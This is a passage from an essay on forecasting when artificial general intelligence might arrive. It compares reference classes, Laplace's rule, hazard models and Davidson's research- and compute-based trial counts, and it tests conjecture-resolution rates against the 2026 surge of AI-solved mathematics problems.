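Some people conclude that AGI has no usable reference class. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a parallel argument in a 2024 essay about the risk of human extinction from AI. An insurer can price insurance because it has records of many similar customers, but nobody has records of anything similar to extinction by AI. Forecasters had suggested comparisons such as the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought these were too remote to be informative and the resulting estimates too unreliable to guide policy.

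The objection also applies to forecasts of AGI's arrival, and it is partly right. Quoting 2.6% without a range is misleading when the highest estimate is 24 times the lowest. But even without a number, a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI by 2036 has to act on some view of how likely it is, and if it does nothing, it is acting as though the chance were small. A rough range is still useful if every figure in it would lead to the same decision.

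The objection also applies to theories. Astronomers on a planet that no large meteor had ever hit could still work out what an impact would do, because they know the physics. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. If two theories fit everything observed so far equally well, those observations give no one a reason to switch from one to the other, and each person's probability depends on which theory they found plausible to begin with.

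This is a serious problem for forecasts of catastrophe, since rival theories might imply the same predictions for everything that happens before the catastrophe. It's less serious for forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because a theory on which AGI is easy implies a higher chance of it each year than a theory on which it is hard. Seventy failures have been enough to discredit a starting probability of 50%, but they are only 1.15 times as likely under a starting probability of 1/1000 as under one of 1/300, so the choice between those two still depends almost entirely on the reference class.

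### Choosing the class before seeing the rate

A forecaster who looks up several rates before choosing a reference class can usually find a respectable class that supports the answer they wanted. The simplest protection is to write down the class, and the reason for choosing it, before looking up any rates.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had experts judge the list. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

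If half of a class succeeds within 33 years, the first-trial probability is 1/34, which gives an 8.8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. If 80% succeeds, the first-trial probability is about 1/9 and the forecast is 11.3%. Someone who wants a high forecast can point out that AGI is software and use the narrower class. Someone who wants a lower one can say that 100 cases are better than a couple of dozen. Both arguments are reasonable, which is why the choice has to come before the numbers. (Neither figure is a good estimate for AGI. Kahn and Wiener picked things they already thought very likely, so their list should be easier than a list of each field's most ambitious goals.)

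Albright's exercise is close to the test Davidson proposed because the list dates from before anyone knew the outcome. However, Davidson wanted predictions that had seemed wildly ambitious.

Mathematics has several lists of this kind, the most famous being the 23 problems David Hilbert published in 1900. The Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026) gives some of these problems the status "Resolved for some cases", so a forecaster needs a rule for whether partial solutions count as successes. A forecaster who sets that rule after seeing the totals can influence the success rate, just as one who picks the reference class afterwards can.

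### Counting the failures

Some counts of solved problems leave out the failures, as Davidson's list of successful technologies does. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) adds up "twenty-six thousand years of waiting" for problems that people or machines had solved, or claimed to have solved, in nineteen months. The total would be the same whether ten or ten thousand problems were still open.

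OpenAI's results in 2026 show how much the number of unreported failures matters. Around the start of August, the company published AI solutions to ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Someone replying on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried.

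In October OpenAI released papers on 372 more problems, and this time the number of attempts was known. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which makes the rate for complete solutions about 6%. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. The October and earlier rates could both be accurate if the earlier problems were easier, but a forecaster who used one to predict the other would have been badly wrong.

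A list fixed in advance avoids most of this. The research group Epoch AI built a list of open math problems to track progress in AI, and its *About FrontierMath* explains that mathematicians helped grade them by significance. According to the reply on Understanding AI, AI systems had by then solved 3 of the 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

Even with a good list, a change in the records may not reflect a change in the rate of success. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left hundreds. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of these changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, and their status changed only because somebody had found or checked the old solution. Bloom was also still adding problems. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, tracks a later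 rise in the resolved share from 35.5% to 47.2%, and warns that the dates are those of database updates. A forecaster who treated them as dates of discovery would see bursts of progress that did not happen.

### How AI Impacts arrived at 1 in 169

Davidson's fourth reference class, notable mathematical conjectures, uses data collected by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Bergal (2020) describes the method in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*. In 2014 the group looked for conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was resolved. The group updated the list in 2020.

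Many of the conjectures were still open, so they were censored cases. The group handled them with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool from medical research. It works through the ages at which conjectures fell, and at each age asks what share of the conjectures still open and still under observation fell then. Take an invented set of four:

- Conjecture A fell after 20 years.
- Conjecture B is 40 years old and still open.
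- Conjecture C fell after 60 years.
- Conjecture D is 100 years old and still open.

At 20 years, one of the four falls, so three quarters survive. B drops out of the calculation at 40 years, because nobody knows what will happen to it after that. At 60 years, only C and D are left, and one of them falls, which halves the surviving share to three eighths. The calculation counts B as a survivor for the 40 years it has lasted and doesn't count it as a failure.

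On the real data, this produced a curve that closely fits a half-life of 117 years:

share still open after *t* years = 2^(−*t*/117)

If the half-life of an open conjecture is 117 years, its chance of being resolved in the next year is 1 − 2^(−1/117), which is 0.59%, or 1 in 169. Bergal also rounds the half-life to about 100 years, which would make the chance 1 in 145.

Bergal lists several ways the data could mislead. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were eventually proved, which makes the rate look too high, or ones that were unusually hard, which makes it look too low. The later part of the curve has few data points. The group also left the last point, at 750 years, out of the fit because no conjectures remained open by then and the spreadsheet could not fit an exponential curve to a zero.

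If some conjectures were much harder than others, the easy ones would be resolved first and the curve would flatten as the hard ones remained. The curve is instead exponential, which means that a conjecture that has survived 200 years is as likely to be resolved next year as a new one. This could be because remembered conjectures are about equally hard, or because the old ones are harder but the growing number of mathematicians has made up for it. The data can't distinguish these explanations.

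This matters when the rate is applied to AGI, because Davidson's formula assumes that failures lower the estimate. The same half-life of 117 years can therefore lead to three different forecasts. The 4.0% forecast for this class starts from a first-trial probability of 1/170, which implies a wait of 169 years for even odds under the formula. Matching the 117-year half-life requires a first-trial probability of 1/118, which gives 5.1%. If failures don't lower AGI's chance at all, as with the conjectures on the curve, the forecast is 5.8%.

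### Trying the rate on later results

A rate estimated from one set of problems should also hold for another. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous open problems and offered a million dollars for each. At the AI Impacts rate, about one of the seven should have been solved in the 25 years from 2001 to 2025. Exactly one was, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. Seven problems are too few to confirm the rate, but the results through 2025 gave no reason to doubt it.

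For 2026, the rate predicted 0.04 successes among the remaining six problems, but at least two were resolved. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours in September. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, after working on it with the company's AI model Claude for about 41 days. At the old rate, the chance of two or more successes that year was about 1 in 1,900.

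Somebody could fairly object that this test picks the seven problems in December 2026, knowing that two had just fallen. A longer list gives a better test. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. The expected number at the old rate is

100 × 1/169 × 1/2 = 0.3

so the count was about 100 times the prediction.

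This comparison is rougher than it looks because the two lists were compiled differently. AI Impacts took its conjectures from Wikipedia, while djbinder selected problems by their mentions in papers. Problems that mathematicians discuss a lot might be easier than average, perhaps because people mention the ones they are making progress on. If the ranking included papers written after the problems were solved, it would also favour solved problems, because solving a problem prompts people to write about it.

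The best answer to the first of these worries is the history of djbinder's own list. The 32 resolutions outnumber all those from 1992 to 2025 combined, so those 34 years had at most 31, or 0.46 per six months. That is not far from the 0.3 that AI Impacts' rate predicts. Progress was at least 70 times as fast as the list's own past average, and the previous record for a whole year was four resolutions.

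Other lists show a jump too. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, as judged by language models that compare them in pairs, rather than by how often papers mention them. At the old rate, 1.5 of the 500 problems should be solved in six months. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release alone offered proofs for 90 of them.

The 32 successes were not independent, since one new idea can settle several problems and one AI model can work on all of them. This makes them weaker evidence than 32 independent successes would be. But even if they came from only five independent breakthroughs, the chance of five or more resolutions in six months at the old rate would be about 1 in 70,000.

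The jump also extended beyond counterexamples, where AI might be expected to do best because a computer can search through many candidates and needs only one that works. djbinder found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%. One of the year's counterexamples came in July, when Alpöge refuted the Jacobian conjecture with a function that met the conjecture's condition everywhere but sent three different starting points to the same place (Fortune, 2026).

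### The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859. With 1860 as the first trial, there were 166 failed years by the end of 2025. Before the proof came, Laplace's rule put the chance of a proof in 2026 at 1/168, and the AI Impacts rate put it at 1/169.

The estimate of 1/168 may still have been reasonable, because unlikely things happen regularly when there are many opportunities for them. With 100 open problems that each have a 1 in 169 chance of being solved per year, at least one should be solved in 45% of years, and its solution will always look surprising to anyone who considers that problem alone. Laplace's rule also always gives a low figure in the year that a very old problem is solved, because the figure depends only on how long the problem has been open.

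A single success can still favour one forecaster over another. Someone who had given the Riemann hypothesis a 10% chance of being solved in 2026 gave the outcome about 17 times the probability that Laplace's rule did, and deserves credit. But if they had also given 10% to every other famous problem in every year since 2000, that credit would soon disappear. To compare this forecaster with Laplace's rule, we need both sets of forecasts for the whole list, including the problems that stayed open.

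P versus NP is one of those. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and Stephen Cook posed it in 1971. Here it is beside two problems that fell:

| Problem | Posed | Failed years to the end of 2025 | Laplace's chance for 2026 | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 166 | 1/168 | Proved |
| Jacobian conjecture | 1939 | 86 | 1/88 | Refuted |
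| P versus NP | 1971 | 54 | 1/56 | Open |

Laplace's rule gave P versus NP the best chance of the three problems of being solved, because it was the youngest. The rule got the order backwards, which means little with only three cases, but the table shows how little information the rule uses. It ignores the subject, the methods available and who is working on the problem.

Laplace's rule gives P versus NP a 1/57 chance, or 1.8%, of being solved in 2027, and the AI Impacts rate gives 0.6%. If 32% of problems are solved every six months, the rate from djbinder's list in 2026, then 68% remain unsolved after six months and 46% after a year, which gives a 54% chance. That is probably much too high, because AI systems are likely to have solved the easier problems first. The lower figures are probably too low, because they come from a time when people worked on such problems without much help from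 AI. The class suggests that the right figure is somewhere in between, but this range is too wide to be much help, since the highest figure is about 90 times the lowest.

P versus NP is still open, but that is no evidence that the rate stayed the same. Even after the best six months on record, 68 of the 100 problems were still open, so any particular problem was more likely to be open than solved. An earlier failure by AI is also weak evidence. According to the reply on Understanding AI, Noam Brown of OpenAI mentioned that the company had tried the Millennium Prize problems (Clay's seven) without success. That was before its agents resolved Navier–Stokes.

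A forecaster can do better by looking at the problem itself. In early October an OpenAI paper proved part of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis places certain solutions of an equation, called zeros, on the centre line of a strip, and the paper ruled them out of the outer eighth on each side. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called this an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the full hypothesis. Anyone who read that and still put the chance of a full proof at 1/168 per year was ignoring the best evidence available. A similar sign for P versus NP came in late November, when Anthropic released a proof resolving a problem that, according to Herbst, computer scientists had treated as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. It is hard to say how much either result should have raised the estimate, because experts are not always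 good at judging which problems are close to a solution. According to a well-known story, Hilbert predicted that he might live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, but that nobody in his audience would live to see a solution to his seventh problem, about certain irrational powers. The seventh problem was solved in 1934, while he was still alive.

### Which rate to use for AGI

The results of 2026 don't change the starting probability for AGI based on mathematics. That probability is meant to describe how hard such a goal looked in 1956, when people worked on both mathematics and AI without machines that could do research. The old rate of 1 in 169 therefore still applies, and the resulting forecasts of 4.0% to 5.8% for 2036 stand if mathematics was a good reference class.

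The assumption that the same rate will apply over the next ten years no longer holds, and pooling the old and new data would not fix it. The top 100 problems had at most 63 resolutions from 1992 to 2025 and those six months of 2026 combined, or about 1.8 a year. That average is too high for a typical year before 2026 and far too low for 2026 itself. It's better to keep the periods separate and ask what changed between them. In this case, the clear change is that AI systems began to solve problems that only people had been able to solve before.

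AGI might have gone through a similar change, but its own record couldn't show it. With 100 problems, a jump in the rate produces noticeably more solutions within months. AGI is a single case, so even if its yearly chance had risen from 0.3% to 10% at the start of 2026, the most likely record at the end of the year would still be 70 failures out of 70. A forecaster who suspects such a change therefore needs a model in which the chance varies with something measurable, such as the amount of research.

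## Choosing how the chance changes as attempts accumulate

Seventy straight failures could occur whether the yearly chance of success has stayed the same, fallen or risen since 1956. Davidson's simple model, which treats the chance as fixed but unknown, gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from his central starting probability of 1/300. The forecast is about 5% if the chance instead depends on the amount of research, and about 10% if it depends on computing power.

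### Survival curves and hazards

A survival curve, written *S*(*t*), gives the chance that no success has come by time *t*. It starts at 1 and falls. The hazard, *h*(*t*), is the chance of success per unit of time at time *t*, given no success so far. If *f*(*t*) is the chance of success per unit of time around *t*, as seen from the start, then

*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*)/*S*(*t*)

Anyone who knows the hazard at every moment can work out the survival curve. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives the relation:

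*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫ *h*), with the integral running from 0 to *t*

After a time *T* without success, a forecast needs only the later part of the curve:

chance of success in a further time *t* = 1 − *S*(*T* + *t*)/*S*(*T*)

One family of curves, the Weibull distribution, can produce several shapes by changing a single number, κ:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/τ)^κ)

The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1 and rises if κ is above 1. The other number, τ, sets the time scale. Suppose four forecasters in 1956 all gave AGI a 25% chance in its first 100 years, roughly what a 1/300 start implies, but disagreed about κ:

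| κ | Hazard | Chance of AGI in 1957–1966 | Chance in 2027–2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falling | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | Constant | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 | Rising steadily | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| 3 | Rising faster and faster | 0.03% | 4.7% |

The forecasts differ by a factor of about 300 for the first decade but only by a factor of three for the coming decade, because seventy years into the century, the shared 25% limits how much they can differ.

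A hazard can also change direction. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) fitted Weibull curves to the lifetimes of facts in knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, but a log-normal curve fitted better. The log-normal hazard rises to a peak and then declines. For most of the lifetimes in the data it was already declining, so older facts were less likely to go out of date. A statistician can find the peak from hundreds of lifetimes, but the wait for AGI is a single unfinished one, so the shape of its hazard has to come from an argument about how people make progress.

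### A constant hazard

If the hazard is always λ, the survival curve is e^(−λ*t*), and the chance of success in a further time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). The time already spent, *T*, does not appear in the formula, so past failures do not affect this chance.

Caves gives the example of an excited atom that decays after 20 minutes on average. If it has lasted 15 minutes, its chance of lasting another hour is e^(−3), or 5%, the same as for a newly excited atom. Physicists know the atom's decay rate from measuring many others like it, so they learn nothing new about the rate from one atom's survival.

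A forecaster who was certain that the chance of AGI was 1/300 per year would give a 3.3% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, whether there had been 70 failures or none. Davidson objects that this forecaster would still say 1/300 after 10,000 years of failure. No one has the data to be that certain. Over a single decade, though, the mistake is small, since a forecaster who started at 1/300 and learned from the failures would give 2.6%. The difference is larger for an optimist who starts at 1/100, who would give 9.6% if certain and 5.6% if learning from the failures.

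### A falling hazard

If a forecaster is unsure of the yearly chance of AGI, their estimate of it falls as failures accumulate, even if the true chance is constant. Suppose the chance is either 10% or 0.1% every year, and both looked equally likely in 1956. The forecaster's estimate for 1957 is the average, about 5%. If the true chance is 10%, a run of 70 failures has a probability of less than 0.1%, so after 70 failures the forecaster is almost certain that the lower rate is correct, and the estimate is 0.11%.

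With a continuous range of rates, the calculation gives a simple curve. Let the weight on each rate λ be proportional to e^(−*b*λ), so that high rates are less believable than low ones. Averaging e^(−λ*t*) with these weights gives

*S*(*t*) = *b*/(*b* + *t*)

*h*(*t*) = 1/(*b* + *t*)

When *b* is 299 years, this is Davidson's model with a starting chance of 1/300 and one virtual success, so it gives the same 2.6% chance for the next ten years. With *v* virtual successes, the survival curve is this one raised to the power *v*.

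Curves like this have a long tail. With the falling hazard, there is a 20% chance that AGI takes more than 1,200 years, compared with 1.8% under the constant 1/300 hazard, and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000 years. Once *t* is much larger than *b*, the curve is almost proportional to 1/*t*^*v*, a form statisticians call a Pareto distribution.

In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) proposed a Pareto distribution for a related forecast. According to *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they forecast when researchers would know how much further progress AGI needs, not when AGI itself would arrive. Their metaphor was an aeroplane that starts taxiing to the runway some time before it takes off. They chose the Pareto distribution partly because people do not know the hazard rate, as argued above, and partly because a curve with no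 built-in unit of time suits someone who has no idea of the time scale.

That is a sensible target for a model that uses so little information. A forecaster who sees that the plane isn't taxiing yet may rule out a take-off in the next few minutes, which the model alone can't do.

Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that a Pareto distribution gives more reason to prepare for early arrival than a less skewed distribution with the same median. The Pareto distribution has a long tail of late arrival dates, but it also gives a higher chance of success soon. For example, if the median wait is another 70 years, a Pareto distribution with one virtual success gives a 12.5% chance of arrival within ten years, while a normal distribution with the same median and a standard deviation of 25 years gives less than 1%.

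### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

Richard Gott reached the same curve without mentioning rates. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and reasoned that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he had an even chance of being there during the middle half of the wall's life. If a quarter of its life was over, its remaining life would be three times its age, and if three quarters were over, a third of its age. He therefore gave even odds that the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

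In 1993, Gott published a general rule that the chance of something lasting for at least another *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*). This is the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule that Sevilla and Erdil derived, so it gives the same 12.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Gott's rule also gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 2,730 years for the remaining wait.

Caves tested the rule on cases where people know the answer. If a stranger is celebrating her 50th birthday, the rule gives her a one in three chance of living past 150. If a prisoner knows that a timer releases poison gas after 30 minutes and has been running for 20, he has exactly ten minutes left, but the rule gives a two in three chance of at least ten more.

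*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) explains where Gott's argument goes wrong. If a large collection of things in progress is seen at random moments, half of them are in the first half of their lives, as Gott says, but this is true only while their ages are unknown. Once someone learns that a thing is 70 years old, they should compare it with other things that have lasted 70 years. How much longer those last depends on what kind of thing they are, not on the random timing of the observation.

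In a milder example, Gott applied his rule in 1996 to the Chicago White Sox, who had not won the World Series since 1917. The rule gave them about a 10% chance of winning by 2005, when they did win. Caves points out that the chance would have been 26% if each of the 30 major-league clubs were equally likely to win each year. We can't tell from one win which figure was better, but the number of clubs is plainly relevant and the rule ignores it.

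Caves accepts the rule for things with no identifiable time scale. AGI research has at least a rough one, because ambitious research usually takes decades. Davidson makes a similar point. The rule gives a 50% chance of success in the second year of research, after one failed year, and the same chance in years 31 to 60, after 30 failed years. Anyone who expected AGI to be hard should find a 50% chance in the second year absurd.

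People often confuse Gott's rule with the Lindy effect, the tendency of some things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might persist, defines the effect as a proportional relationship between expected remaining life and present age. It shows that lifetimes must then follow a power law, as in a Pareto distribution.

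The popular version of the Lindy effect, "it has lasted 70 years, so expect another 70", can mean that 70 years is either the median wait or the average wait. If it is the median, the curve has one virtual success, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 12.5%. If it is the average, the curve has two, and the chance is 23%. (With one virtual success, the tail is so long that the average is infinite.) The two chances differ by almost a factor of two, so a forecast that cites the Lindy effect is ambiguous unless it states which meaning it uses.

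The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that uncertainty about the rate can produce the effect even if the true hazard is constant or rising. A forecaster's estimate for AGI can therefore fall even if researchers are getting closer every year.

### Searching without putting anything back

Each failure in a search rules out one place to look, whereas a drawing pin that lands on its side can still land either way on the next toss.

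In an example from Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), someone is 80% sure that a letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely. Each therefore starts with a 10% chance. After *k* empty drawers,

chance that the letter is in the next drawer = 1/(10 − *k*)

chance that it is in the desk at all = (8 − *k*)/(10 − *k*)

| Empty drawers so far | Next drawer | Anywhere in the desk |
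|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% |
| 4 | 17% | 67% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Each empty drawer lowers the chance that the letter is in any of the remaining drawers, but raises the chance that it is in the next one, because fewer drawers are left. So someone who finds repeated failure discouraging and someone who thinks success is getting closer can both be right.

Suppose AGI researchers have a list of 100 approaches, try one a year, and are 80% sure that exactly one of them works. At the start, the chance of success within ten years is 8%. After 70 failures, it is 18%, although the chance that the list contains a working approach has fallen from 80% to 55%. If the list has 1,000 approaches, the same 70 failures raise the ten-year chance only from 0.80% to 0.85%.

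The chance of success rises substantially only once the search has covered much of the list, and nobody knows how long the list of possible approaches to AGI is. People also add approaches as they learn, and they may need to put failed ones back, since an approach that failed for lack of computing power could work with more. The model is much better suited to a narrower search, such as testing every known material for a lamp filament.

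### Several things to achieve

The hazard can rise for another reason: AGI may need several advances, and nobody could have made all of them in 1957. Davidson's model of this gives each component its own first-trial probability, 1/*N*, and one virtual success. AGI arrives when the last of *k* components is finished. If the components are independent, the chance that all of them are finished within *n* years is

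(*n*/(*N* + *n* − 1))^*k*

More components make AGI harder, so he raises the first-trial probability of each one until the chance of AGI in the first 100 years is the same as before. That isolates the effect of the shape. Here is the running example, with the 100-year chance held at 25%:

| Components | First-trial probability of each | Chance of AGI in 1957–1966 | Chance in 2027–2036, after 70 failures |
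|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | About 1/100 | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| 10 | About 1/16 | 0.01% | 4.2% |
| 100 | About 1/2.4 | Less than 0.001% | 4.5% |

The hazard in this model starts very low, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. This shape removes the oddest feature of the simple model, in which the hazard was highest in 1957. But even with 100 components, the forecast for 2036 less than doubles.

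Davidson also simulated a stricter version in which researchers must complete the steps in order, at most one per trial. The hazard stays low for longer in this version. With ten steps, it overtakes the simple model's hazard after about 50 years, and from then on the two differ by no more than a factor of about two.

They agree because the forecaster knows only that something is still missing, and it may be a single step. With two components, there is a 58% chance after 70 years that researchers have finished one of them. If they have, the chance of finishing the other by the end of 2036 is 5.6%. If they have finished neither, the chance of finishing both by then is 0.3%. The 3.4% in the table is the average of these two chances, weighted by how likely each case is.

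Knowing how many steps remain therefore matters far more than knowing the original number. This is why assuming three unmet, independent requirements cut Davidson's forecast under Laplace's rule from 20% to 0.8%.

The agreement also depends on holding the 100-year chance fixed, but a forecaster may be more confident about the chance over 500 years. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, the simple model gives AGI a 33% chance in its first 500 years and a 0.9% chance by the end of 2036. If AGI has 100 independent components and the 500-year chance stays at 33%, the forecast for 2036 drops to about 0.08%. Davidson thinks this view deserves some weight but does not justify confidence, because it implies that a serious field starts with almost no chance of reaching its goal within a century.

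### Measuring attempts by research

Models with several steps still count a year in the 1960s as the same amount of work as a year in the 2020s. Davidson's alternative counts a trial each time the total number of researcher-years (one person working for one year) spent on AI grows by 1%.

He derives this from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress:

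d*A*/d*t* = δ*LA*^φ

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. φ describes how earlier progress affects later work. A positive φ means that past discoveries make researchers more productive, and a negative φ means that new ideas are getting harder to find. Davidson assumes that φ is below 1, because during the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly steady rate. If φ were 1, technology would have improved faster and faster.

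Dividing both sides by *A*^φ and adding up over time turns *L* into *R*, the total researcher-years so far:

*A*^(1−φ)/(1 − φ) = δ*R*

Solving for *A* gives

*A* = *kR*^*m*, where *m* = 1/(1 − φ) and *k* is a constant

A 1% rise in total research, *R*, therefore multiplies the level of technology, *A*, by 1.01^*m*, whether it happens in 1960 or in 2030. If φ is 0.5, *m* is 2 and each 1% rise in research improves the technology by 2.01%. Davidson assumes that every 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% rise in total research has the same chance of producing it as any other.

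The argument depends mostly on that last assumption, which doesn't follow from the equation. It amounts to saying that nobody knows even roughly how much research AGI needs, so doubling a small total is as likely to produce AGI as doubling a large one. Davidson also tried counting each researcher-year as a full trial. In a field that grows exponentially, this concentrates the probability in a few decades, and he thought such a narrow range implied too much knowledge about the date.

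The number of trials depends on how fast the field grows. Davidson preferred to measure this by the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades, and he rounded this to 11%. At that rate the field grows by 1% about 10.5 times a year, so the 70 years since 1956 contain 734 failed trials and the next ten years will contain 105.

The first-trial probability has to match the new unit. A 1/300 chance per year means even odds after 299 years. Davidson treats that as fair for a field that grows at a typical rate, and he takes 4.3% a year as typical, the average growth in the effective number of US researchers from 1930 to 2014. At 4.3%, 299 years contain 1,265 rises of 1%, so the first-trial probability is 1/1,266. The usual formula then gives

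105/(1,266 + 734 + 105 − 1) = 5.0%

The forecast is nearly twice the 2.6% from calendar years because AI research has grown faster than research in general. In 2021 the same method gave 8%, compared with 4% for calendar years.

The growth rate is the weakest input. Davidson found growth rates from 3% a year, for AI publications over the previous decade, to 21%, for attendance at large conferences. Using these rates for the whole period gives forecasts from 2.0% to 6.9%. If typical fields grow at 8.6% instead of 4.3%, AI looks less exceptional and the 5.0% forecast falls to 3.2%. Counting only from 2000 raises the forecast to 6.4%.

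All of these rates measure human effort. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, as they did in mathematics in 2026, counting researchers or conference attendees will miss some trials.

### Measuring attempts by computing power

Progress in AI might depend more on the size of the largest systems than on the number of people working on them. Davidson therefore tried another definition of a trial, a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to train one AI system. This amount is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, the process by which a system learns from data.

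Davidson started with the computing power that $1 would buy in 1956, about 650,000 operations based on his price figures. By 2020 the largest run was for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 operations and cost $4.6 million. A tenfold increase contains 231 rises of 1%, so his count up to GPT-3 comes to about 4,100 failed trials.

To set a first-trial probability, he compared computing power with research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for one image-recognition task by a factor of 44 in seven years. Total research on AI roughly doubled in that time. Since a factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, he treated one doubling of research as worth five doublings of computing power. A 50% chance of success after 1,265 rises in research then becomes a 50% chance after 6,325 rises in computing power. As seen from 1956, the chance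 reaches 50% at about 10^33 operations.

Davidson also tried two starting points from biology. A human brain might perform about 10^24 operations in 30 years of life, and he supposed that AGI had even odds of arriving by the time a training run was that large. The nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution might have performed about 10^41 operations. He tried even odds at that point too, this time ignoring any run below 10^21. In a fourth version, he spread the probability evenly over every tenfold increase from 10^21 to 10^41. This is equivalent to the desk example with 20 drawers, one for each tenfold increase. Giving the desk a total probability of 80% comes close to reproducing his results.

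The biological figures are highly speculative, as he says. A brain's operations and a computer's may not be comparable, and engineers don't have to repeat evolution. The 10^24 version has also had a clear test, since larger runs have not produced AGI.

For a recount, the size of the largest run at the end of 2026 is less important than it seems. AI companies seldom publish such figures, so this table assumes 10^27 operations:

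| Version | Runs grow 10-fold by 2036 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | Davidson's forecasts in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with research | 2.0% | 4.0% | 7.6% | 7% and 13% |
| Even odds at 10^24 | 2.5% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 9% and 16% |
| Even odds at 10^41 | 3.7% | 7.1% | 13.3% | 13% and 22% |
| Even spread, 80% by 10^41 | 5.3% | 10.5% | 21.1% | 15% and 29% |

Assuming 10^26 or 10^28 instead changes these figures by at most about one percentage point. Future growth matters much more because it determines how many new trials there will be.

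The last column gives two forecasts, one if the largest run in 2036 costs $100 million and one if it costs $100 billion, both with computing power 100 times cheaper than in 2020. Over ten years, the same growth rates would make the largest run about 120 times or 9,000 times its present size, so the 100-fold and 10,000-fold columns are close equivalents. Davidson reached his central estimate of 15% by weighting the four versions equally and giving similar weight to the two spending levels. The same average is now about 10%, or 3.4% if runs grow only tenfold by 2036.

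These are the three ways of counting trials side by side, using his central assumptions:

| Trial | Davidson's forecast in 2021 | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 4% | 2.6% |
| 1% more total research | 8% | 5.0% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest run | 15% | About 10% |

Part of the gap between the first row and the last comes from the start date. Two of the four computing versions begin at 10^21 operations, so they leave out nearly all the failures of the twentieth century. Without those two, the computing forecast is about 6%, close to the figure for research.

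Both kinds of effort-based trial also assume that progress is smooth, with every 1% rise in research or computing power equally likely to bring success. The jump in solved mathematical problems in 2026 does not fit that assumption. For an effort-based model to produce a rate 70 times the old one, research or computing power would have had to start growing about 70 times as fast. A model with several steps can produce such a jump without any change in effort, because the hazard stays close to zero until only one step is missing.

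## Allowing for impossibility and for several models at once

Nearly every model so far makes AGI certain to arrive eventually, but 70 years of failure are also what we would see if AGI were impossible. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and a 1/300 chance that it would arrive in the first year if it was possible. After 70 failures, that 20% becomes 24%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 2.0% instead of 2.6%. The same calculation can combine any number of rival models. Davidson used it to reach his 2021 forecast of 8%, which falls to about 4% when updated to the end of 2026, with more failures on record and less time left.

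### Why the models leave out "never"

With a first-trial probability of 1/*N* and one virtual success, the chance that the first *n* years all fail is

(*N* − 1)/(*N* + *n* − 1)

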